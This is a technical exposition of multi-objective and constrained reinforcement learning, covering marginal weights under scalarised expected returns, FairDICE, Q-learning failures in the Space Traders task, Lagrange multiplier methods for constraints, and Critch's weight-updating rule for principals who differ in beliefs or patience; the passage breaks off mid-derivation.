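Under SER, the marginal weights at a policy's average return can be used to check whether the policy is optimal. Suppose $u$ has a gradient, $\mathbf{x}^*$ is the best attainable average return, and $\mathbf{y}$ is any other attainable average. The attainable averages form a convex set, so the agent can also reach the point a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from $\mathbf{x}^*$ to $\mathbf{y}$. Moving there changes the utility by about $\varepsilon\,\nabla u(\mathbf{x}^*)\cdot(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{x}^*)$. This change cannot be positive, because $\mathbf{x}^*$ is already the best, so

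$$\nabla u(\mathbf{x}^*)\cdot\mathbf{x}^* \;\ge\; \nabla u(\mathbf{x}^*)\cdot\mathbf{y}\quad\text{for every attainable } \mathbf{y}.$$

The optimal policy also maximises a fixed weighted sum whose weights are the gradient of $u$ at that policy's average return.

If $u$ is concave, the converse holds too. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so if no $\mathbf{y}$ has a higher weighted sum than $\mathbf{x}^*$, none has a higher utility either. For a concave $u$, a policy is therefore optimal under SER exactly when it maximises the weighted sum given by its own marginal weights.

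In the earlier example, where $u$ is the logarithm of the Nash product, the best average is (5,5) and the marginal weights there are $(\tfrac15,\tfrac15)$. Because these weights are equal, the two extreme actions and all their mixtures have the same weighted reward, although only the even mixture maximises $u$.

The tie does not depend on the symmetry of the example. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a single choice between two actions, where $b_1$ earns (1,4) and $b_2$ earns (3,1). Under the same utility function, the best policy chooses $b_1$ with probability 7/12. Its average return is (1.83, 2.75), so its marginal weights are about (0.545, 0.364).

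| Policy | Average return | Weighted sum | Nash product of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $b_1$ | (1, 4) | 2 | 4 |
| $b_1$ with probability 7/12 | (1.83, 2.75) | 2 | 5.04 |
| Always $b_2$ | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 |

A tie like this occurs whenever the best policy has to choose at random. If the weights made $b_1$ even slightly better than $b_2$, always choosing $b_1$ would have a higher weighted sum than the mixture, so the mixture could not be optimal. The right weights therefore make the two actions equally good, and slightly different weights make the agent choose the same action every time.

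Recalculating the weights from the latest policy does not help. An agent that always chooses $b_1$ has marginal weights of (1, 0.25), which favour $b_2$. If it switches to always choosing $b_2$, its weights become (0.33, 1), which favour $b_1$, so it switches back and forth forever.

It works much better to calculate the weights from the average of everything the agent has received so far. Suppose the agent starts with $b_1$ and then always takes the action with the higher weighted score at its running average. Its first twelve choices are

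$$b_1,\ b_2,\ b_1,\ b_2,\ b_1,\ b_2,\ b_1,\ b_1,\ b_2,\ b_1,\ b_2,\ b_1.$$

It has then chosen $b_1$ seven times out of twelve, which is the optimal share. It maximises a weighted sum at each step without deliberate randomness, and the changing weights produce the right mixture.

### Optimising over state-action frequencies

With more than one state, the agent also has to account for how its actions affect which state it reaches next. It cannot work out the best action in each state separately, because under SER the value of a reward depends on what the agent earns in other runs.

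The usual solution is to choose all the actions together. Let $d(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency with which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, scaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1. These are the frequencies that explained why the attainable averages form a convex set. The problem is then to choose $d \ge 0$ to maximise

$$\sum_i u_i\Big(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\Big)$$

subject to the condition that, for every state $s$,

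$$\sum_{a} d(s,a) \;-\; \gamma\sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a') \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s).$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the previous state and action. The first term is how often the agent is in $s$, and the second is how often it arrives there from a previous step. Their difference must equal how often it starts in $s$. This condition rules out impossible plans, such as spending all day at the station without ever travelling there.

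The average returns are linear in $d$, so if every $u_i$ is concave, the whole objective is concave in $d$. It therefore has no local peaks that could trap a search below the best value. After solving the problem, the agent can recover its policy by dividing each $d(s,a)$ by the total frequency of the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

This policy may choose actions at random, but it does not need a record of accrued reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues note that with logarithmic utility and a single state, the problem resembles the Eisenberg–Gale programme, a classical method for finding a fair and efficient market equilibrium.

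### A game against a player who resets the weights

The same problem can be written as a game between two players, one choosing the policy and the other the weights. For logarithmic utility, this follows from the identity

$$\log x = \min_{w>0}\big(wx - \log w - 1\big),$$

where the minimum is at $w = 1/x$. If $\mathbf{x}(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$, then maximising $\log x_1 + \log x_2$ is the same as solving

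$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mathbf{w}>0}\ \big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}(\pi) - \log w_1 - \log w_2 - 2\big].$$

The first player chooses a policy to maximize the expression in brackets, and the second chooses weights to minimize it. Lower weights reduce the weighted sum but increase the $-\log w_i$ terms. The second player's best choice is the marginal weight, $w_i = 1/x_i$, which is higher for objectives with lower returns.

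*Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) develops this reading for goals that are concave in the state-action frequencies. Each time the second player resets the weights, the first player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward, so any standard algorithm can serve as the first player. The latest policy may keep changing from round to round, but if both players learn well enough, the average of the policies approaches the solution, as the running average did in the twelve choices above.

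### Learning the weights from recorded data

FairDICE uses a similar max-min problem to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. For each objective, it learns a multiplier $\mu_i$, which equals the marginal weight $u_i'$ at the optimum. The user chooses the utility function but doesn't have to supply weights.

A learner can misjudge actions that rarely appear in its recorded data. FairDICE therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's state-action frequencies depart from those in the data. This penalty also breaks ties. In the example with $b_1$ and $b_2$, suppose the data contain $b_1$ 70% of the time. With the penalty that Kim, Lee and colleagues use, the best policy chooses $b_1$ about 66% of the time, between the 70% in the data and the 58% that would be best without a penalty. If we hold the learned weights fixed, maximising the weighted sum minus the penalty gives the same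 policy. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so some fixed weights do identify the best policy for the penalised problem. The bonus for randomness in Lu and colleagues' CAPQL removes ties in much the same way.

They tested this in small random environments by adding noise to the learned weights and training again with the weights fixed. Performance was best without noise and fell as the noise increased.

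In another test, an agent walked through four rooms, and reaching each of three goals was a separate objective. The data came from 300 runs in which the agent moved at random. The table compares the random policy with two policies that FairDICE learned. Jain's index measures how even the returns are, and equals 1 when they are all the same.

| Measure | Random policy | Trained on total return | Trained on the Nash product |
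|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the log returns | −16.10 | −17.33 | −10.77 |
| Total return | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Jain's index | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.996 |

The policy trained on total return favoured the nearest goal. Training on the Nash product made the returns almost equal and reduced the total by only about 5%.

On five simulated robot tasks with two objectives each, Kim, Lee and colleagues compared FairDICE with three methods that take weights as an input. They ran each method with 30 weight vectors and recorded its best Nash score. FairDICE matched or beat these scores with a single learned policy. It also did well on a task with three objectives, where they tried 50 weight vectors for the other methods. FairDICE should avoid even more runs when there are more objectives, because the number of weight vectors in a grid grows exponentially with the number of objectives, while FairDICE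 adds only one number per objective. However, FairDICE requires a concave utility function, and its results depend on data quality and the size of the penalty.

### Why learning action values can miss the best policy

Many multi-objective algorithms extend Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and picks the best one. Under SER, this approach can fail even in a small problem if chance affects which states the agent reaches.

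*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called Space Traders. A spaceship takes goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It chooses one of three routes for each leg.

| Route | Outward leg: chance of success | Outward leg: average time | Return leg: chance of success | Return leg: average time |
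|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The user wants at least an 88% chance of completing the journey and, subject to that, the shortest average time. This utility is a threshold rule, so it is not concave. If the agent cannot choose at random, its best policy is to go out directly and return indirectly, which has a 90% chance of success and takes 14.5 time units on average.

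Q-learning usually finds a different policy. The agent receives the success reward only at the end, so it has none when it reaches planet B, whichever route it took. It then chooses the direct route back, which is faster than the indirect one and has a 90% chance of success, above the 88% threshold. This choice doesn't account for the ships that never reached B. With that return route, only the indirect outward route keeps the overall chance of success above the threshold. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units.

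Ding and colleagues trained this method 20 times, and it ended with the best policy in one run. They suspected that random errors in the estimated values were part of the problem, so they repeated the test with a learning rate that gradually fell to zero. The results became stable, but all 20 runs ended with the slower policy, which showed that the one earlier success had been luck. These results confirm a 2022 study by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley that used the same task.

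They then tried three remedies:

| Method | Best policy found, constant learning rate | Best policy found, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reward of −1 for losing the ship | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Estimates that include runs that never reach the current state | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing a complete policy before departure | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

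Two of the remedies failed when Ding and colleagues changed the task slightly. With the extra penalty, none of 20 runs found the best policy after they added a stop on the direct outward route, so that the ship could be lost later in the journey. The method with extra estimates failed when they swapped the times of the two legs, which made the indirect route out and the direct route back the best policy. It kept choosing the policy that had been best before the swap, apparently because its estimates included exploratory actions that the final policy would not take. Choosing a complete policy in advance avoids the underlying problem, but the number of policies grows too fast, from 9 with two states and three actions to 59,049 with ten states and the same three actions.

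This is only one small task with one kind of utility function. Ding and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with neural networks, which add their own errors. They suggest methods that adjust the whole policy at once, but most of these produce stochastic policies, which some applications cannot use.

If the user allows randomness, the agent can do better than any of the nine policies. Suppose it teleports on the outward leg 80% of the time, takes the indirect route otherwise, and always returns indirectly. It then succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes an average of 11.2 units. A weighted sum explains this policy if each percentage point of success is worth 0.9 units of time, because teleporting and the indirect route then tie on the outward leg and the direct route is worse than both. This value of 0.9 is the price of the constraint, because raising the required chance of success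 by one point would make the average journey 0.9 units longer.

### Targets that no fixed weights can secure

More generally, a user may want to maximise one objective while keeping the average returns on others above their targets $c_i$. The standard approach gives each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and maximises

$$x_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x_i - c_i),$$

where $x_0$ is the average return on the main objective. For fixed multipliers this is an ordinary weighted sum, so it has the same problem with ties.

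*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a monitoring problem. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least one third of its time in each region and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at the base. One optimal policy is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

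With fixed multipliers, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step in a region. (The targets only subtract a constant.)

| Multipliers | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to the base as often as possible, which is half the time |
| The larger one above 1 | Stays in that region permanently |
| Equal and above 1 | Stays in whichever region it enters first |
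| Both equal to 1 | Anything, because every policy scores the same |

In the first case, the two regions together get half of the agent's time, although they need two thirds. In the next two cases, one of the regions gets no time in the long run. The correct multipliers are (1, 1), but they don't help the agent choose a policy, because the expression above equals $1 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$ for every policy. This value does match the best policy's performance, since a third is the largest share of its time that the agent can spend at the base while meeting both targets.

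### Multipliers as a record of the deficit

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep changing the multipliers while the agent runs. They divide time into blocks of $T_0$ steps, and after block $k$ they update each multiplier:

$$\lambda_{i,k+1} = \Big[\lambda_{i,k} - \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{block }k}\big(r_i(s_t,a_t)-c_i\big)\Big]_+ .$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier changes, and the plus sign keeps the multiplier from going below zero. The monitoring problem uses $\eta = 0.5$ and blocks of ten steps. If the agent spends a whole block away from region 1, the shortfall is 1/3, so $\lambda_1$ rises by about 0.17. If it spends the whole block in region 1, $\lambda_1$ falls by about 0.33.

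A multiplier that starts at zero and never has to be cut off at zero is simply a running total of the shortfall:

$$\lambda_{i,k} = \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t=0}^{kT_0-1}\big(c_i - r_i(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

With these settings, a multiplier of 1 means that the agent has spent 20 fewer steps in the region than it should have. Around that point the region becomes worth more than the base, so the agent goes there and stays until the deficit shrinks. Like accrued reward under ESR, the multiplier summarises the part of the agent's history that affects what it should do next. The cut-off at zero limits how far exceeding a target can offset a later shortfall.

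In the experiment, the agent switched abruptly between leaving region 1 immediately and staying there. It never spent exactly a third of a block in the region, but it averaged a third over all 1,000 blocks. A deficit of about 20 steps is only 0.2% of 10,000 steps, so it matters little.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works in general under three assumptions:

1. Some policy exceeds every target by a positive margin.
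2. The rewards are bounded.
3. The average reward in a block is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average.

The agent must also maximise the weighted sum for its current multipliers. In each run that continues indefinitely, its long-run averages then meet every target with probability 1. The expected average return on the main objective falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $\eta$. A smaller step size therefore brings the agent closer to the optimum but also lets larger deficits build up. With $\eta = 0.05$ in the monitoring problem, the agent would fall about 200 steps behind before it reacted.

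The third assumption may fail in practice, because what happens in a short block depends on where the agent starts. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove a version that replaces this assumption with sufficiently long blocks and a more technical condition.

The guarantee does not apply to any single policy the agent uses along the way. If the operator stopped updating the multipliers and kept the latest policy, the agent might stay in one region forever, so the updates have to continue after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues first train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, much like Abels and colleagues' weight-conditioned network. They then deploy it with all multipliers starting at zero and use the update rule to set the weights.

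The more common approach updates the policy and the multipliers together during training. It can also meet the targets on average, but the agent has to relearn its behaviour each time the multipliers change. In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for region 1 passed 1 after about 382,000 blocks, but the agent did not start staying in that region until about block 390,000, and the deficit kept growing in the meantime. Another option is to save all the policies from training and pick one at random, but storing that many neural networks is impractical.

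### Four regions and an earlier geometric method

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested their method on a square area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, respectively. They trained the policy for a million iterations, then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers at every step. All 100 runs met all four targets, and on average the agent exceeded them comfortably. Targets that were harder to meet had higher average multipliers. The test had no main objective, so it doesn't show how much reward the method gives up to meet several targets at once.

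Steering by observed averages is an older idea. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) gives the agent a target set of acceptable average reward vectors. When the observed average is outside the set, the agent finds the nearest point in the set and uses the direction towards it as its weights. In the monitoring problem, an agent that had spent 50% of its time in region 1 and 20% in region 2 would put all its weight on region 2. The method builds on approachability, a theory of repeated games with vector payoffs, and is designed to work even if other agents act unpredictably or try to interfere.

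### A separate multiplier for each state

A limit on the average can allow serious violations at particular moments. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that must keep a safe distance from other vehicles at all times. A large average distance does not make up for one collision. They therefore constrain every state from which the car can stay safe, requiring that no violation ever follows from it.

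Each of these constraints needs its own multiplier, so $\lambda$ becomes a function of the state. Some states cannot meet the constraint. For example, if a fast car is already too close to an obstacle, it will crash whatever it does. The multiplier for such a state would grow forever, so Yu and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on it.

With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, so researchers estimate them with a neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training these networks tends to be unstable. The multipliers respond late to changes in the policy, so they are first too low to prevent violations and then too high. A neural network can make this worse, because raising the multiplier near an obstacle may also raise it in safe places nearby. Later updates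 may also erase a correct penalty for a dangerous state that the agent has stopped visiting.

Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a penalty based on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, before the multiplier has had time to respond. It also calculates a target for each state's multiplier,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s)+\rho F(s),\,0\},$$

and trains the network to match it. Here $F(s)$ measures the violations that will follow from state $s$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier methods adjusted the network's parameters directly in response to violations, which can change the multipliers by the wrong amounts.

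Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight simulated tasks, such as driving to a target around obstacles, with five training runs per task. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and safety, and it trained much more stably than an earlier multiplier network. When they replaced the new training rule with the earlier one, the oscillations increased. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, rising in the area around each obstacle as the agent moved faster and needed more distance to brake.

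These experiments allowed a small amount of violation, since a strict limit of zero can make the agent too cautious. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the multipliers converge and that the policies approach an optimal one. The proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, and that the return is concave and the constraints convex in the policy. The usual way to justify the concavity and convexity assumptions is to optimise over state-action frequencies, but they say this is difficult to extend to a separate constraint for every state.

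ALaM also differs from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method in that its multipliers do not have to keep changing after deployment. They shape what the policy learns, but the trained policy takes only the state as input. Whether the agent brakes near an obstacle therefore depends on its position and speed, not on its safety record so far.

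## Serving principals who differ in beliefs or in patience

Accrued reward and unmet constraints change the weights because of what each objective has received so far. If the objectives belong to people who disagree about how the world works or discount the future at different rates, an agent that starts with a plain weighted sum of their utilities also has to change the weights over time, regardless of what each person has received.

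The same rule covers both cases. Principal $i$ starts with weight $w_{i,0}$, and after each step the agent multiplies the weight by a factor:

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\, f_{i,t}.$$

If the principals differ in beliefs, the agent multiplies principal $i$'s weight by the probability, under principal $i$'s beliefs, of what the agent has just observed. If they differ in patience, it multiplies the weight by principal $i$'s discount factor. The agent can rescale the weights to sum to one at any time, since only their ratios matter.

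### A bet on the colour of a cake

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved the result for beliefs, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents it again with the same example. In it, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before it cuts it.

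If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects $0.9\times30 = 27$. When they program the robot, both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights can produce this plan. Let $r$ be Alice's weight and $1-r$ Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. Whatever the colour, the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if $r$ is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if $r$ is below 1/3, and splits it if $r$ is in between. The plan is still impossible when two options tie. At $r = 2/3$, for example, the robot could use the colour to choose between giving Alice everything and splitting the cake, but Bob would never get more than 20.

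The robot starts with equal weights and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to the observed color. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes $0.5\times0.9 = 0.45$ and Bob's becomes $0.5\times0.1 = 0.05$, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling.

| Choice | Score with equal weights | Score after a red cake | Score after a green cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 | 3 |
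| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 | 27 |

The robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, as they both wanted. The starting weights matter little here, because any weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same two decisions. The strength of the disagreement matters more. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split it. Both would prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

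### Where the factor comes from

Critch describes each principal's view of the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the full state. The principals agree on what the agent can do and observe, but each has their own probabilities and their own utility function for the whole run. Before the agent starts, each principal judges a policy by its expected utility under their own beliefs.

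The agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, so the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

for some nonnegative weights, where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average taken with principal $i$'s probabilities. These weights are constant. They start to change only when we work out what the agent should do after a particular history.

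Suppose the agent has taken actions $a_{<t}$ and made observations $o_{\le t}$. Call this history $h$. Principal $i$'s probability for $h$ is the product of two terms. One is $P_i(o_{\le t}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t}))$, the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. The other is the probability $\pi(h)$ that the policy chooses those actions, which is the same for both principals because they both know the policy. The runs that begin with $h$ therefore contribute the following to the weighted sum:

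$$\pi(h)\Big[\,w_1 P_1\big(o_{\le t}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t})\big)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid h] \;+\; w_2 P_2\big(o_{\le t}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t})\big)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid h]\,\Big].$$

The agent's choice after $h$ does not affect its options after any other history, so it should choose the action that maximises the expression in brackets. Principal $i$'s effective weight is therefore $w_i P_i(o_{\le t}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t}))$, and each new observation multiplies it by another factor. The recursion works backwards from the last step because each expected utility depends on the agent's later actions.

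The agent also has to use Alice's beliefs to estimate what an action will do for Alice, and Bob's beliefs to estimate what it will do for Bob. If they hold the same beliefs, their probabilities are always equal, so the weights keep their original ratio, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The update has the same form as Bayes' rule. The agent behaves as if a hidden coin flip had decided at the start whether Alice or Bob is right about the world, and as if it should maximise the utility of whoever is right. Each observation is then evidence about how the coin landed. If the cake is red, Alice gets it because Bob accepted a bad result in a case he thought unlikely, in return for a good one in the case he expected. The colour is not evidence that she deserves the cake, though Critch suggests that someone who followed such a rule might feel that they were discovering the answers to moral questions by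 looking at the world.

### An agent on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule on a small grid called FrozenLake. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the agent slips on the ice in one move out of five. The agent observes its position, so it can detect whether it has slipped.

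In one run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but each successful move multiplied the second principal's weight by 0.8 and left the first principal's unchanged. After eight successes, the second principal's weight had fallen to about 17% of its initial value ($0.8^8$), and the agent turned towards goal 1.

In the other run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once, and no later observation could have restored it. The rule therefore severely penalizes a principal who is certain and wrong. A principal who had allowed even a small chance of slipping would have kept some weight.

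Desai and colleagues also used 100 simulated continuations to estimate how much reward the losing principal still expected at each point. In the first run, the second principal's expectation stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They note that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

The experiment confirms that a planner can follow the formula in a simple case, but it can't show whether people would accept the result. NIPS (2018) published both the paper and its reviews, and one reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality when they often prefer a fairer outcome. The reviewer also thought principals might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the agent to use them.

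### What the principals must know and accept

The theorem assumes that the principals disagree even though their beliefs are common knowledge. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a white ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each assumes that the other probably drew a black one, so both think that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An agent that adopted their shared opinion would plan for an odd number. But someone who knew how they had reasoned could work out that both had drawn white balls, so the total was two. If the two people compared opinions, they would work it out too and change their minds.

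Sharing information can remove the reason for a bet. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, cites Milgrom and Stokey's theorem that two traders will not want to trade if they differ only in their information and this is common knowledge between them. Critch's rule is meant for disagreements that remain after the principals share what they know. Before that, they may also want to bargain over the information itself. Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower starting weight if Bob told her something that improved her forecasts.

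The other major assumption is that the principals stay committed to the agreement. When the cake turns out to be red, Bob will get nothing and would rather split it. The robot's policy is dynamically consistent, since giving Alice a red cake was the plan from the beginning, but Bob now has a reason to break the agreement. If the loser could always insist on a split, each would get 20 whatever the colour, and there would be no bet. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after the agent has settled their bets. Their model gives the principals no control over the agent once it is running.

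The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Giving Alice all the weight is Pareto optimal too, but Bob would not agree to that if he could do better alone. As with other weighted sums, ties can make it hard to reach a particular compromise. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly to curve the Pareto front, and Lu and colleagues' bonus for randomness has a similar effect.

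### Agreement based on opposed errors

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but they can't both be right. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each would have got by splitting it.

Whatever the true odds, the plan leaves at least one of them worse off on average than splitting the cake would. If the true probability of a red cake is $p$, Alice averages $30p$ and Bob averages $30(1-p)$, so the total is always 30, compared with 40 for splitting. The total falls because the first half of a cake is worth 20 to each of them and the second half only 10. If the two halves were equally valuable, the plan would not reduce the total, but one person's average gain would still be the other's loss.

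Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they would welcome that. Others value the old way of life and expect it to survive with a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation willing to pay for the bridge should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it. An outside observer needs reasons for a choice and has only the people's own reasons to draw on, which in this case conflict.

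Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If both want to fight, at least one is badly mistaken, and it would be odd for society to endorse the duel just because they both prefer it.

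Their solution is to require Pareto indifference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities. Without further conditions, some weights could be zero or negative.

This leads to a different rule for the robot. With equal weights in both the sum and the average, it starts by giving red and green a probability of 0.5 each. If it then sees a red cake, it uses Bayes' rule to weight Alice's and Bob's beliefs 0.9 to 0.1 in its future forecasts. But the weights on their utilities stay equal, so it splits the cake. Under this rule, accurate beliefs give a principal more influence over the agent's predictions but not over its goals.

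*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a less restrictive test. A trade counts as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails the second condition because Alice gains only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3.

The test allows people with different beliefs to share risks. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist's start-up will earn \$10 million if it succeeds and lose the \$1 million invested in it if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is only 30%, but puts up the \$1 million in return for half the profit. The investor's stake is worth $0.3\times5 - 0.7\times1 = 0.8$ million dollars on average by the investor's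 estimate, and more by the computer scientist's. The deal would make sense to both of them if they agreed on either estimate.

Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, restrict unanimity to beliefs that society could consider reasonable. Representing beliefs as sets of possible probabilities does not avoid the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces similar impossibility theorems for these imprecise beliefs to spurious unanimity too.

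### Arguments for letting the principals bet

In a paper about financial speculation, Duffie sees no good philosophical reason to stop two investors from betting against each other if they know they are trading only because they disagree and nobody else will suffer. For Alice and Bob, overruling the bet means giving them a plan that both consider worse. Duffie is more open to intervention when someone has a demonstrable neurological condition, as in some gambling addictions.

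Duffie also points out that people's choices may not reveal whether they differ in beliefs or in tastes. Suppose Alice thinks red and green are equally likely, but a red cake gives her 1.8 times the usual utility and a green one only 0.2 times. Getting the whole cake if it is red is then worth $0.5\times1.8\times30 = 27$ to her, and getting it if it is green is worth 3. These are the same values as before, so she would make the same choices. If Bob's tastes were the reverse of hers, giving red cakes to her and green ones to him would yield a true total of 54, compared with 40 for splitting. An agent that learned only from their choices could not distinguish this case from the one in which they are betting on different beliefs.

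In the original example, we know that neither of them cares about the colour. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue that people can often tell beliefs from tastes in real life too. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, or to tell a friend that their odds are unreasonable, but not to tell a friend that they are wrong to prefer apples to bananas. An agent could therefore ask its principals what they believe instead of inferring it from their choices, although this relies on them answering accurately.

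A rule against bets also has to be consistent across trades. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who must meet three conditions. The regulator must allow any trade between people with identical beliefs, allow several unrelated trades of this kind when people make them together, and allow each of two unrelated trades alone if it allows them together. Only a policy of allowing every trade meets all three conditions. A defender of the no-betting test would have to reject one of them, and the third looks the easiest to give up, because a trade that is half of a hedge can be a gamble by itself.

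Critch and Russell have a more practical reason for allowing the bet. People decide whether to share an agent based on what they expect from it. If two countries cannot agree on how a jointly owned AI system should act, each may build its own, and the resulting race would give both less time to make their systems safe. An offer that each side values at 27 is easier to accept than one it values at 20, even if part of the extra value is an illusion. But this argument depends heavily on both sides keeping to the agreement, since the side that loses the bet will be worse off than under an equal split and will have more reason to withdraw.

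Critch's theorem therefore describes what principals with different beliefs would agree to much better than it describes what would benefit them. This gap narrows as their beliefs converge. Pitis (2023) notes that the bargain is also worse for the group if the agent knows more than its principals, and concludes that it would be better to align the principals' probabilities where possible.

### Different discount factors

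*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities but allows their discount factors to differ. A household robot might serve a couple who have no reason to be equally patient, for example. Pitis asks for a way of combining the principals' preferences that satisfies four axioms:

1. The principals and the group all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility.
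2. Their preferences are dynamically consistent, so that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans is the same as tomorrow's.
3. The group's preferences satisfy Pareto indifference, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
4. The method works for any principals who satisfy the first two axioms, and each principal's preferences make some difference to the result.

Pitis proves that no method satisfies all four conditions if the group's preferences depend only on the current state and what may happen next. The theorem requires at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

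The main step of the proof compares two plans that start tomorrow. Let $\Delta_i$ be the advantage of the first plan over the second for principal $i$, measured tomorrow. Today, principal $i$ values that advantage at $\gamma_i\Delta_i$. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group adds up these values with fixed weights, which gives

$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2.$$

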